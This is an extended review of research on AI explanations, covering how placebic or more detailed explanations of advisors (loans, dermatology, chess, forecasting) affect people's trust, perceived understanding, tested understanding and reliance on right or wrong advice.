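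When people try to explain how a zip works, they lower their ratings of how well they understand it. The usual account is that the attempt exposes gaps in their knowledge. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports six experiments and a reanalysis of existing data in which people who explained one thing also lowered their ratings for unrelated things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. Meyers (2023) reports the same effect in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence. If so, asking applicants to explain a loan advisor in their own words would reduce false confidence, but it might also shake the confidence of someone who understood the advisor quite well. A test would still be needed to tell these applicants apart.

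### Unread explanations and empty ones

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense that they understood the algorithm, even if they never opened the explanation. They argue that having the option to read an explanation makes people feel empowered, which fosters the illusion. Consistent with this, the effect depended on how much people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. The illusion can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good grounds.

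*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, as a related cause, that people may believe they already "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If either explanation is right, a loan website could make applicants feel they understand more by adding a link labelled "How we reached this result", whatever the linked page contained.

Applicants who did open the page might find a sentence that is worded like a reason but explains nothing. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason.

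*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a small study of a nutrition app in which placebic explanations raised perceived trust about as much as real ones. The paper's own experiment also tested what people had learned. Online workers who knew the rules of chess practised on up to ten puzzles involving two tactics, forks and pins. When a participant made a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received the recommendation with a reason they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

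Solving a puzzle in fewer moves and less time earned a higher score. In the test puzzles, people who had received usable reasons averaged 0.129, against 0.102 for those given placebic explanations and 0.110 for those given none. Only the difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant. The placebic group had done well in practice, averaging 0.130, but its score fell by about a fifth once the help stopped. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant, or how well the assistant explained things.

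Shymanski and colleagues had expected almost any explanation to satisfy people more than none, but people who received no explanation were about as satisfied as the others. The researchers suspect that the explanations were annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Only about 30 people in each group gave ratings, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Many participants described themselves as intermediate or expert players, so not all were non-experts. The experiment is better evidence that ratings can miss a real difference in learning than that empty reasons please people as much as good ones.

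### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Even an accurate explanation that people find easy can leave them with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read explanations from an imagined home health system that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The researchers used models simple enough for every explanation to be completely faithful to the model, so any mistake came from how people read the explanations.

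Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of feature importance, a map showing how the prediction changed as two inputs varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

Participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself on statements that the explanations settled. They did much worse on open statements, which the explanations did not settle. Their best result on these was 39%, with the counterfactual, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. One open statement was that higher BMI and insulin would increase the model's predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart could not settle this, because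 it showed how much each measurement mattered overall but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk.

Some of these errors may reflect common sense. Many people know that obesity increases the risk of diabetes, so someone who answered "true" could have been right about the model but wrong about what the chart showed. People may also be reluctant to answer "cannot infer" in a quiz. But prior knowledge doesn't easily explain the pattern in confidence. On the settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, but on the open statements, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

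Participants found the map and the bar chart easier to understand than the other two explanations, but they were also more likely to miss the limits of these two. A company that asks customers which explanation is easiest might therefore choose one that they would over-generalise. The counterfactual can also mislead. An applicant who reads that £4,000 less debt would bring approval may conclude that debt was the decisive factor, though an extra £8,000 of income would also have brought approval.

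People can also misread information about the limits of the AI. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied 16 nurses and ward managers who were trained in the subject of the advice but were not AI specialists. A prototype predicted how many staff a ward would need and showed the uncertainty of each forecast as a shaded band. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

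Participants averaged 0.94 or more when asked which days required action, on a scale where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. Their average was 0.38 when they had to identify the days on which the forecast of care demand was least uncertain. Questionnaires about trust, explainability and user experience showed no significant difference between versions with and without the band. With 16 participants, the study could have detected only large differences, but the low scores on the uncertainty question suggest that people can read a forecast well enough to plan shifts and still not see where it is least reliable.

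### What recent studies tested

Truss and colleagues found that adding a language model's text to charts increased participants' agreement with a single statement, "I understand how the model works". Two details give some reason to doubt that a test of understanding would have shown the same gain. Although each text had six parts, participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also told the language model to end by describing how the system helps real users and to include improvements in accuracy where it could. The text for a tool that checks circuit boards included the claim that the tool had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the tool more, but it doesn't help anyone understand the heatmap beside the text.

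In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether 4,302 online workers, about one in six of whom worked in health care, could tell if a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. A control group worked alone, a second group saw an AI's answer, and a third also saw which words the answer was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". For each sentence, the researchers compared the majority answer of at least three people with an expert's.

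The explanations helped most with sentences that the control group had got wrong. When the AI was right about such a sentence, participants made the correct decision 76.4% of the time with its answer alone and 88.9% of the time with an explanation as well. When the AI was also wrong, explanations raised the figure from 25% to 50%. They made no significant difference for sentences that the control group had read correctly.

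Readers could check these explanations against the sentence in front of them, an advantage that many other explanations lack. If the AI called a finding abnormal because of the words "left" and "canal", a reader could see that the reason was poor. The researchers collected the data in 2019, using a simple model that looked for particular words and pairs of words, so the result may not carry over to the fluent prose of current language models. The questions also tested people's understanding of the report, not of the AI, though the report is probably what matters to a patient.

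A trial published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026 also tested knowledge of the subject. *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (Practical Dermatology, 2026) describes the 2,345 participants as people in the US who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year. They saw photographs and medical histories from real cases and imagined that the cases were their own. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes three groups. One used ordinary tools such as web searches. Another used a prototype from Google, where Sayres and Liu work, which displayed three to seven possible conditions with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. The third used the same display, but a panel of dermatologists had supplied the conditions, to imitate an AI that was always right.

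The AI made people more willing to name the condition and more likely to name it correctly. The exact figures here come from Lutton (2026), *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, and the results for next steps come from Sayres and Liu.

| | Ordinary tools | AI | Dermatologists' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to name a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | not reported in these accounts |
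| Named the right condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | no significant improvement | 63.5% |

People who named no condition counted as not having named the right one, so subtracting the second row from the first gives the share who named a wrong condition. That share was about 33% with ordinary tools and 40% with the AI. The AI nearly tripled the number of right answers, but wrong answers also increased because more people were willing to guess. Participants who used the AI were also more confident in their guesses.

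Naming the condition correctly more often did not lead to better decisions about what to do, such as whether to try a home remedy or see a doctor urgently. In the AI group, 30% of choices were less urgent than a dermatologist would recommend, compared with 27% in the control group. Sayres and Liu suggest that the information was too general because it described each condition but not how severe the case was. Even people who saw the conditions dermatologists had identified chose the right next step only slightly more often than the control group, so a more accurate AI with the same display would probably not help much.

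The tool did not significantly improve people's answers about whether to see a doctor, which is the important question for someone with a worrying mole. A trial that measured only naming and confidence would have made the tool look like a clear success.

### Explanations that improved test scores

Some explanations do improve tested understanding. Xuan and colleagues summarise a university admissions study by Cheng and colleagues, in which an interactive interface and one that showed the algorithm's inner workings both raised it. People who used the second interface learned more about the algorithm but did not feel that they understood it better, possibly because it gave them too much information at once. This is the opposite of what happened in the loan example.

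Clara Bove and colleagues, as summarised by Xuan and colleagues, found that showing people several counterfactuals improved both their tested understanding and their satisfaction. For example, the toy loan advisor could show the applicant that either £4,000 less debt or £8,000 more income would have changed its advice. The applicant could then work out that the model treats £1,000 less debt like £2,000 more income.

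The successful explanations seem to have given people something they could use on the next question. An interactive interface lets them change an input and see the result, which is good practice for predicting the effects of other changes. The useful chess explanations described a pattern that players could look for in the next puzzle. The loan rationale gave the applicant no numbers and no way to test a change.

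This also makes the better scores harder to interpret. Someone who has spent ten minutes changing inputs has practiced for a test about changed inputs, and may do less well on other kinds of questions. The problem is harder for loan applicants, who may have to apply what they learned months later, after their circumstances have changed.

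## What more detail does to trust and understanding

If applicants fail a test of understanding, a lender might decide that its explanation is too short and add detail. An explanation's level of detail is how many factors, steps or reasons it gives, and how precisely. Not all forms of extra detail help the applicant in the same way.

### Five ways to add detail

Each row of this table adds a different kind of detail to an explanation from the toy loan advisor.

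| What increases | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Your debts and missed payments counted against you. | Your debts, missed payments and income counted against you, and your time in the job counted for you. |
| Steps | You score 52 and need 60. | The average applicant scores 66. You lose 4 points for income, 7 for debts and 6 for missed payments, and gain 3 for time in the job. That makes 52, and you need 60. |
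| Precision | Your debts counted heavily against you. | Your debts cost you 7 points. |
| Length | Expect refusal because of your debts. | We have looked carefully at your application and expect the lender to refuse it, and the reason for this is the debts that you currently have. |
| Scope | Your debts cost you 7 points. | Every applicant loses 2 points for each £1,000 of debt above £2,500. |

The longer text in the fourth row contains no new information, so readers can't learn more about the model from it. The rule in the last row is short, but an applicant could use it to work out the effect of paying off any amount of debt.

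Experiments usually change several of these things at once. *Inhibitors and Enablers to Explainable AI Success* (Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues, 2022) varied both the number of features and the depth of the explanation. Its 90 participants, mostly university students, played a version of the game show *Deal or No Deal* with an AI agent that advised them whether to accept the bank's offers. The simple explanation had three subsections and the complex one had eight. Having an explanation helped overall with aims such as trust and understanding. But the best predictor of success was how far participants attributed human characteristics to the agent, which has little to do with the content of an explanation.

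### Longer explanations that reassured customers

The most direct evidence on level of detail comes from marketing. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues ran two experiments with invented companies whose websites gave AI recommendations. Detailed explanations worked better than short ones. The researchers had expected the reverse because of information overload, the confusion that occurs when people receive more information than they can process.

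In the first experiment, 249 people entered details of their health and fitness goals, and a company called FitAI recommended a nutrition and wellness plan. Some participants saw a 55-word explanation that listed the main variables behind the recommendation. Others saw a 120-word explanation that also gave some information about the calculation. Participants then rated their understanding and their "perceived assurance", which is roughly how far they felt the company had addressed worries about privacy, security and honest dealing.

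The longer explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.50) and perceived assurance by 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52). These figures appear to be in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person, so both effects are small. The interval for understanding reaches zero, so that result is fragile.

The second experiment compared explanations that differed more in detail. A company called CoverAI recommended car insurance to 235 people. The short explanation (53 words) listed four variables, such as traffic near the driver's home and phone use at the wheel, in order of importance. The long one (398 words) also explained the calculation and the risk assessment. Nizette and colleagues also varied whether the explanation appeared automatically or only after people pressed a button labelled "Read the explanation". Average perceived understanding,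 out of 5, was as follows:

| | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Shown on demand | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The coefficient for detail was 0.45 for perceived understanding (0.10 to 0.78) and 0.52 for perceived assurance (0.18 to 0.86). The button reduced the effect on understanding by 0.51, to about −0.06, which is practically zero. It also seemed to weaken the effect on assurance by 0.35, but that change was not statistically significant.

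Nizette and colleagues had predicted that detail would help more if people controlled the display. They suggest that these people have to find their own way through the information, which adds to their mental load. A simpler possibility is that some people never pressed the button, so the length of the text could hardly have affected them.

To measure trust, the researchers asked whether participants believed the system was competent, acted in the user's interest, and was honest and unbiased. They did not estimate a direct effect of detail on these beliefs. Their statistical model assumes that detail affects trust only through perceived understanding and perceived assurance. In the second experiment, assurance had a coefficient of 0.58 for perceived competence, while understanding had 0.18 directly and also raised assurance by 0.43. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives a rough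 idea of how much each one contributes when the explanation appears automatically:

- detail → assurance → competence: 0.52 × 0.58 ≈ 0.30
- detail → understanding → competence: 0.45 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08
- detail → understanding → assurance → competence: 0.45 × 0.43 × 0.58 ≈ 0.11

About three-fifths of the estimated gain in perceived competence did not come through participants' self-rated understanding. The longer text seems to have worked largely by reassuring people. This breakdown depends on the assumed order of cause and effect, though, because participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire. Someone who already trusted the system might have rated their understanding more highly for that reason.

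Believing the system was competent and honest made people more willing to accept the service, and greater acceptance was associated with a stronger intention to buy it. Participants also wrote that they wanted more detail. One wanted to know whether the suggestions were reasonable, because they could not trust AI without being sure it was safe.

Neither experiment tested understanding, for example by asking participants to predict what CoverAI would recommend to a driver who stopped using their phone at the wheel. People commonly overrate how well they understand mechanisms, so the higher ratings could reflect real learning, false confidence or both. Nizette and colleagues call for research into whether explanations create an illusion of understanding. Many participants were also not quite non-experts. In the first experiment, 47% rated their knowledge of AI as good or excellent, and in the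 second 38% did, although only 22% said the same of their knowledge of insurance.

### Fuller explanations that reduced confidence or use

Other experiments suggest that more detail can put people off. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so an explanation can list the exact reasons for an action.

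In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, a staff card was available, and a colleague called Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out. The agent also preferred its own card to a colleague's and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A *contrastive* explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. This explanation needs only two of the six parts, because it is enough to say that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it.

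In the experiment, 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Without an explanation, median trust was 3.33 out of 5 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. With full explanations, it was between 3.0 and 3.17 for both. Winikoff describes this as a reduction in trust, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that full explanations are worse for trust than none.

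Two other results are firmer. People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people given full ones (medians of 3.5 and 3.67). In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less likely than people given none to believe that the system had done what it should. When Winikoff later showed all the participants both explanations side by side, they preferred the full version in exactly the two scenarios where it had lowered readers' confidence in the system.

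In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues measured reliance as well as trust. They asked 609 online workers to manage an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, most participants made their own estimate, received an AI's recommendation, and then chose between the two. Some read only general information about AI. Others learned why the system made its recommendations, how it calculated them step by step, or both. Another group saw the AI's running profit next to their own.

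| What participants received with the advice | Followed the advice | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it recommends | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profit | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People with the fullest explanation followed the advice significantly less often than people with general information, but reported slightly more trust on average. The difference in trust became significant once the researchers accounted for how often each person had used the AI. When demand varied more, people followed the AI more often but trusted it less.

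Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI, and following its advice throughout would have raised profits by about 10% on average. The fullest explanation therefore led participants to reject good advice more often. Altintas and colleagues attribute this to "computational overconfidence", in which participants who had seen the calculation could imitate it and wrongly concluded that they could do better. They may have understood the algorithm quite well and still misjudged their own ability.

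### Detail and what people actually learn

None of these experiments compared how much people learned from shorter and longer explanations. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) had already done so on a small scale. It separated two properties of an explanation. *Soundness* is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"). *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). For the toy loan advisor, "your debts lowered your score by 7 points" is sound but incomplete. Soundness is close to faithfulness, and completeness is one form of detail.

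Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs from a real music recommender while a researcher gave them explanations on paper. The system picked artists popular with similar listeners, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. To make the explanations more complete, the researchers showed more of these similar listeners and added the system's confidence in its choices and an overview of the process. To make the explanations less sound, they described a single tree instead of the 100, or a rule about one feature of the music.

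After each song, participants said why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones, in these answers and in a final questionnaire, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. The group with the most complete and sound explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and only people in that group correctly described how the system selected songs. Most people with a medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to work best and the fullest explanations to overwhelm people.

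With about four people in each group, a few quick learners could have produced this pattern. Participants also had a researcher beside them asking questions, which people using a loan website would not have. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that detail only creates an impression of understanding. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for people's understanding, but participants found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

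The format of an explanation may not matter much if the amount of information stays the same. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg cooker to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI suggested settings that were close but not quite right. Participants cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three with one, shown as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The three formats gave much the same guidance on which settings to change.

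People succeeded with 29% of eggs without explanations and 54% with them. Average ratings of how well people understood the recommendations rose from 3.38 to 3.92 out of 5, and trust, measured by a questionnaire, also rose. The researchers found no significant difference between the three formats on any of these measures.

The comparison between formats is fair because the researchers assigned people to formats at random. The comparison with no explanation is weaker because the eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The explanations also contained extra advice. One told people to set the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, when the right value was 0.7. The better eggs show that people could use this advice, but they don't show whether people understood the machine.

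In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), Rago, Palfi and colleagues found that the format and method of explanations affected ratings. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students explanations of a cancer risk prediction. One was a chart made with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Others, in a chart or in text, used a simpler method that changes one feature to a healthy baseline value and reports how the predicted risk changes.

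Members of the public rated their understanding higher with the text than with the SHAP chart (6.55 versus 5.62 out of 10), and their trust was also higher (5.41 versus 4.82). Participants then chose which of four sentences correctly described the percentages. The public did about as well as they would have by guessing, and scored no better with one method than with the other. The text gave percentages to three decimal places, such as 30.793% for difficulty swallowing, but many readers did not know what the figures meant.

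This is the closest match to the claim that an explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. But the text was no more detailed than the chart, since both covered the six most important features. The test may also have been too hard to detect a modest difference, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why detail might raise or lower trust

People may take detail as a sign of competence. Nizette and colleagues draw on signalling theory, which holds that customers who can't judge a service directly look for clues to its quality. Wienrich and colleagues cite a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which people who thought an explanation was too simple were more likely to reject the advice, while thinking it too complex had no significant effect. That result fits this account, as do the lower ratings that Lu and colleagues found for a simple decision tree.

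A sign of quality is useful only if a bad service can't easily imitate it. A human adviser who writes a detailed report has at least spent time on the case. But a language model can write 400 words in support of almost any recommendation with very little computation, so the length of its explanation is poor evidence that the recommendation is good.

These experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea of information overload, which would have the opposite effect. In Nizette and colleagues' first experiment, people with the longer text did not feel more tired. In Chakraborty and colleagues' study, ratings of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100 when people had explanations, though by then they had also had more practice.

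The best evidence for overload comes from *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a study of 32 people who read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote critiques of it. When detailed explanations appeared all at once, they did not consistently produce better critiques than summaries. When the details appeared in steps, people wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. Participants still found summaries more comfortable. These results are tentative because each group had only eight people, but they suggest that how much detail people see at once matters more than the total amount.

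Detail can also expose real or apparent flaws. Someone may accept a drone's route until they learn that the drone prioritized speed over battery life, and then think the route was a bad choice. This could explain the lower confidence in two of Winikoff's scenarios, although Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex. Losing trust is good if the flaw is real, but the bread-shop managers underrated a good algorithm after seeing how it worked.

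### When the reader lacks the background

Extra detail is no help to readers who can't connect any of it with something they already know. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* turns this problem into a mathematical model. An explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows N_K of the others. The explainer tries concepts one at a time without knowing which are shared. As soon as one turns out to be shared, the explanation succeeds, because the explainer can lead the listener from that concept to the new one. If all the explainer's concepts connect to one another, the expected number of attempts is:

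N_R / (N_K + 1)

Suppose the explainer knows 100 concepts. With one shared concept, success takes 50 attempts on average, with four it takes 20, and with 19 it takes five. A little background knowledge therefore saves a lot of time. The formula also implies that an AI that gains knowledge will be harder to understand if its users learn nothing new, since N_R grows while N_K stays the same.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is high enough. Failures also give both sides reason to think they have less in common than they hoped. Suppose an advisor has ten concepts left to try on a loan applicant, who is equally likely to share five of them or none. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, it becomes more likely that the applicant shares none, and the chance falls to about 19% for the second attempt and 11% for the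 third. If an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance is at least 15%, the two should give up after two failures. Giving up can then be rational even when a good explanation exists, since the first two attempts will both fail two times in nine even if the applicant shares five of the concepts.

By this account, each new sentence in an explanation is another attempt to connect with something the reader already knows, and it may fail. A technically minded lender could add feature scores and details of how it trained the model without mentioning anything familiar to the applicant, such as the ordinary reasons banks worry about debt. One sentence about those reasons might help the applicant more than all the technical detail.

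The model makes explanation easier than it is in life by assuming that everyone is honest and communicates perfectly, and that the listener will follow any chain of reasoning, however long. But it also makes explanation harder by assuming that the explainer searches for an explanation without knowing what the listener is likely to know. A good loan officer would begin with what most customers know, and a lender could find this out by testing its explanations on customers. The conclusion that people may always have to trust complex AI systems therefore seems too strong, at least for loan advice. The model is also purely theoretical, with no accompanying experiment.

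When the search fails, the listener has to reject the advice or accept it on trust. The paper warns that language models make it more tempting to accept the advice, because they can produce convincing but spurious explanations. People who accept such explanations may then ask for fewer real ones.

### The results side by side

A dash marks a gap, where there is no result for that outcome.

| Study and comparison | Trust | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding |
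|---|---|---|---|
| Nizette and colleagues, 120 words against 55 | Up, by way of assurance | Up slightly | — |
| Nizette and colleagues, 398 words against 53, shown automatically | Up, by way of assurance | Up | — |
| Nizette and colleagues, 398 words against 53, on demand | Unclear | No real change | — |
| Winikoff, full explanation against none | No significant change | — | — |
| Winikoff, full explanation against contrastive | Down | Down in one scenario of six | — |
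| Altintas and colleagues, why and how against general information | No significant change, but people followed good advice less | — | — |
| Kulesza and colleagues, fullest explanations against the others | Lost when explanations were very unsound | — | Up, with 17 participants |
| *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, detailed against summary | — | — | Better critiques, mainly when detail came in steps |
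| Chakraborty and colleagues, any explanation against none | Up | Up | —, though more eggs succeeded |
| Rago and colleagues, text against SHAP chart (public) | Up | Up | No difference between methods |

These studies only partly support the claim that more detail increases trust without improving understanding. Nizette and colleagues' experiments support the link between detail and trust, at least for insurance and wellness advice, and suggest that much of the effect comes from reassurance. They do not show whether customers learned anything. Extra detail helped in the two small studies that examined what people could do with it, though in one of them mainly when it was given in steps. Rago and colleagues found higher trust without better test scores, but they changed the method and format, not the amount of detail.

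More detail doesn't reliably increase trust either, given Winikoff's results and those from the bread shop. To test the whole claim, researchers would have to give people shorter and longer explanations of the same advice, measure their trust, and ask them to predict what the advisor would recommend in new cases. None of the larger studies in the table did all three.

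## What explanations do when the advice is wrong

An explanation that raises people's trust in an AI advisor will probably lead them to follow more of its advice. This helps them when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong. Average trust ratings can't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers have to know which advice was wrong and look separately at what people did with it.

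Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, observe that earlier research mostly tried to get people to follow as much AI advice as possible. That goal doesn't suit an imperfect AI adviser meant to help its user, though it would suit a financial adviser who earns a bonus for selling a product and would rather the client not question the recommendation.

### Two rates of reliance

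Schemmer and colleagues object to the obvious measures, the share of right advice people follow and the share of wrong advice they reject, because these mix reliance with agreement. If an applicant has already decided to apply and the loan advisor then recommends applying, the applicant follows the advice without necessarily relying on it. When the advice is wrong, it also matters whether the advice led the person to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

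Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and then let them revise their decision. They leave out cases in which the advice matches the first decision. Two rates summarise how people respond when it doesn't:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the advice is wrong.

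Reliance is more appropriate when both rates are higher. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity across domains is still limited. The method may also underestimate how much people overrely on advice from consumer services. A loan website usually shows its advice at once, and people who have not yet committed to an answer may defer to it more.

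### One hundred loan applicants

Suppose 100 people ask a loan advisor whether to apply, and its advice is right for 80 of them. They can only apply or not apply, so anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. They accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, which is 70% without an explanation and 85% with one.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice (out of 80) | 56 | 68 |
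| Reject wrong advice (out of 20) | 6 | 3 |
| Make the right decision (out of 100) | 62 | 71 |

The explanation leads 12 more people to follow right advice and three more to follow wrong advice, a net gain of nine right decisions. The lender could truthfully report that its explanation improved people's decisions, but it didn't make them any better at telling right advice from wrong. With or without the explanation, 80% of the advice they accept is right, and so is 80% of the advice they reject. They would do just as well accepting 85% of the advice at random, and better still accepting all of it, which would give 80 right decisions.

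The gain depends entirely on the advisor's accuracy. It equals the rise in acceptance multiplied by the difference between the numbers of right and wrong recommendations:

0.15 × (80 − 20) = 9

If the advisor were right for only 40 of the 100 people, the same explanation would lead to three fewer right decisions, since 0.15 × (40 − 60) = −3. Even with the better advisor, the explanation would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than four times as harmful as ignoring right advice.

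To calculate the two reliance rates, we also need to know what people would have decided on their own. Suppose 40 of the 80 people who get right advice and 10 of the 20 who get wrong advice are right at first. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer the advisor confirms.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 40 switch to right advice (40%) | 28 of 40 switch (70%) |
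| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 10 keep their right answer (60%) | 3 of 10 keep it (30%) |

One rate rises by 30 points and the other falls by 30, so their sum stays at 100%. The sum is always 100% when people switch to wrong advice as often as to right advice. An explanation that helped people tell right advice from wrong would raise the sum.

Sometimes no explanation could help people tell when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people do best to always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate. Judging each case separately is worthwhile only if some of the errors have a pattern that people can recognise, as when an AI loan advisor is often wrong about self-employed people.

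### More right decisions without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern close to the one in this example. They asked 240 people who were not professional car buyers to judge the prices of used cars, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received an explanation in ordinary prose.

Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of right decisions rose by about three percentage points. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Unlike the imaginary loan applicants, the participants had some ability to do this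 without explanations, since they accepted right advice more often than wrong advice.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants how the AI had judged the car from its photographs alone and from its specifications alone. When the two judgements agreed, people who could see them accepted right advice more often than people who could not (80.0% compared with 70.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same model, so they could easily share mistakes. When the judgements disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to what people did.

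The result fits a wider pattern. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people often fail to distinguish right from wrong AI advice, and that explanations have rarely helped them and the AI do better together. But the balance of gains and losses seems to vary with the type of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues tested feature importance explanations with 200 people, and according to Mishra and colleagues, these led people to adopt right advice more often without making them reject wrong advice less often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with example cases switched to right advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but were less likely than people with no explanation to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. The estimates were imprecise, with the second effect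 somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

The largest of these experiments concerned skin conditions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the detailed figures here come from the preprint.

The lay participants first read a short guide to recognising melanoma and answered practice questions. Each then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two, so the researchers could measure the harm from wrong advice directly, which the *JAMA Dermatology* trial did not do in the results described earlier.

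The researchers assigned each participant one of four kinds of support. The basic version gave the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The others explained the diagnosis with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for reasons. Its texts could be plausible, but they did not report how the other model had reached its diagnosis.

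With AI support, lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| Support | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

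Types of support that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The overall gains did not differ significantly between the four types, but the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with the language model's text than with basic support.

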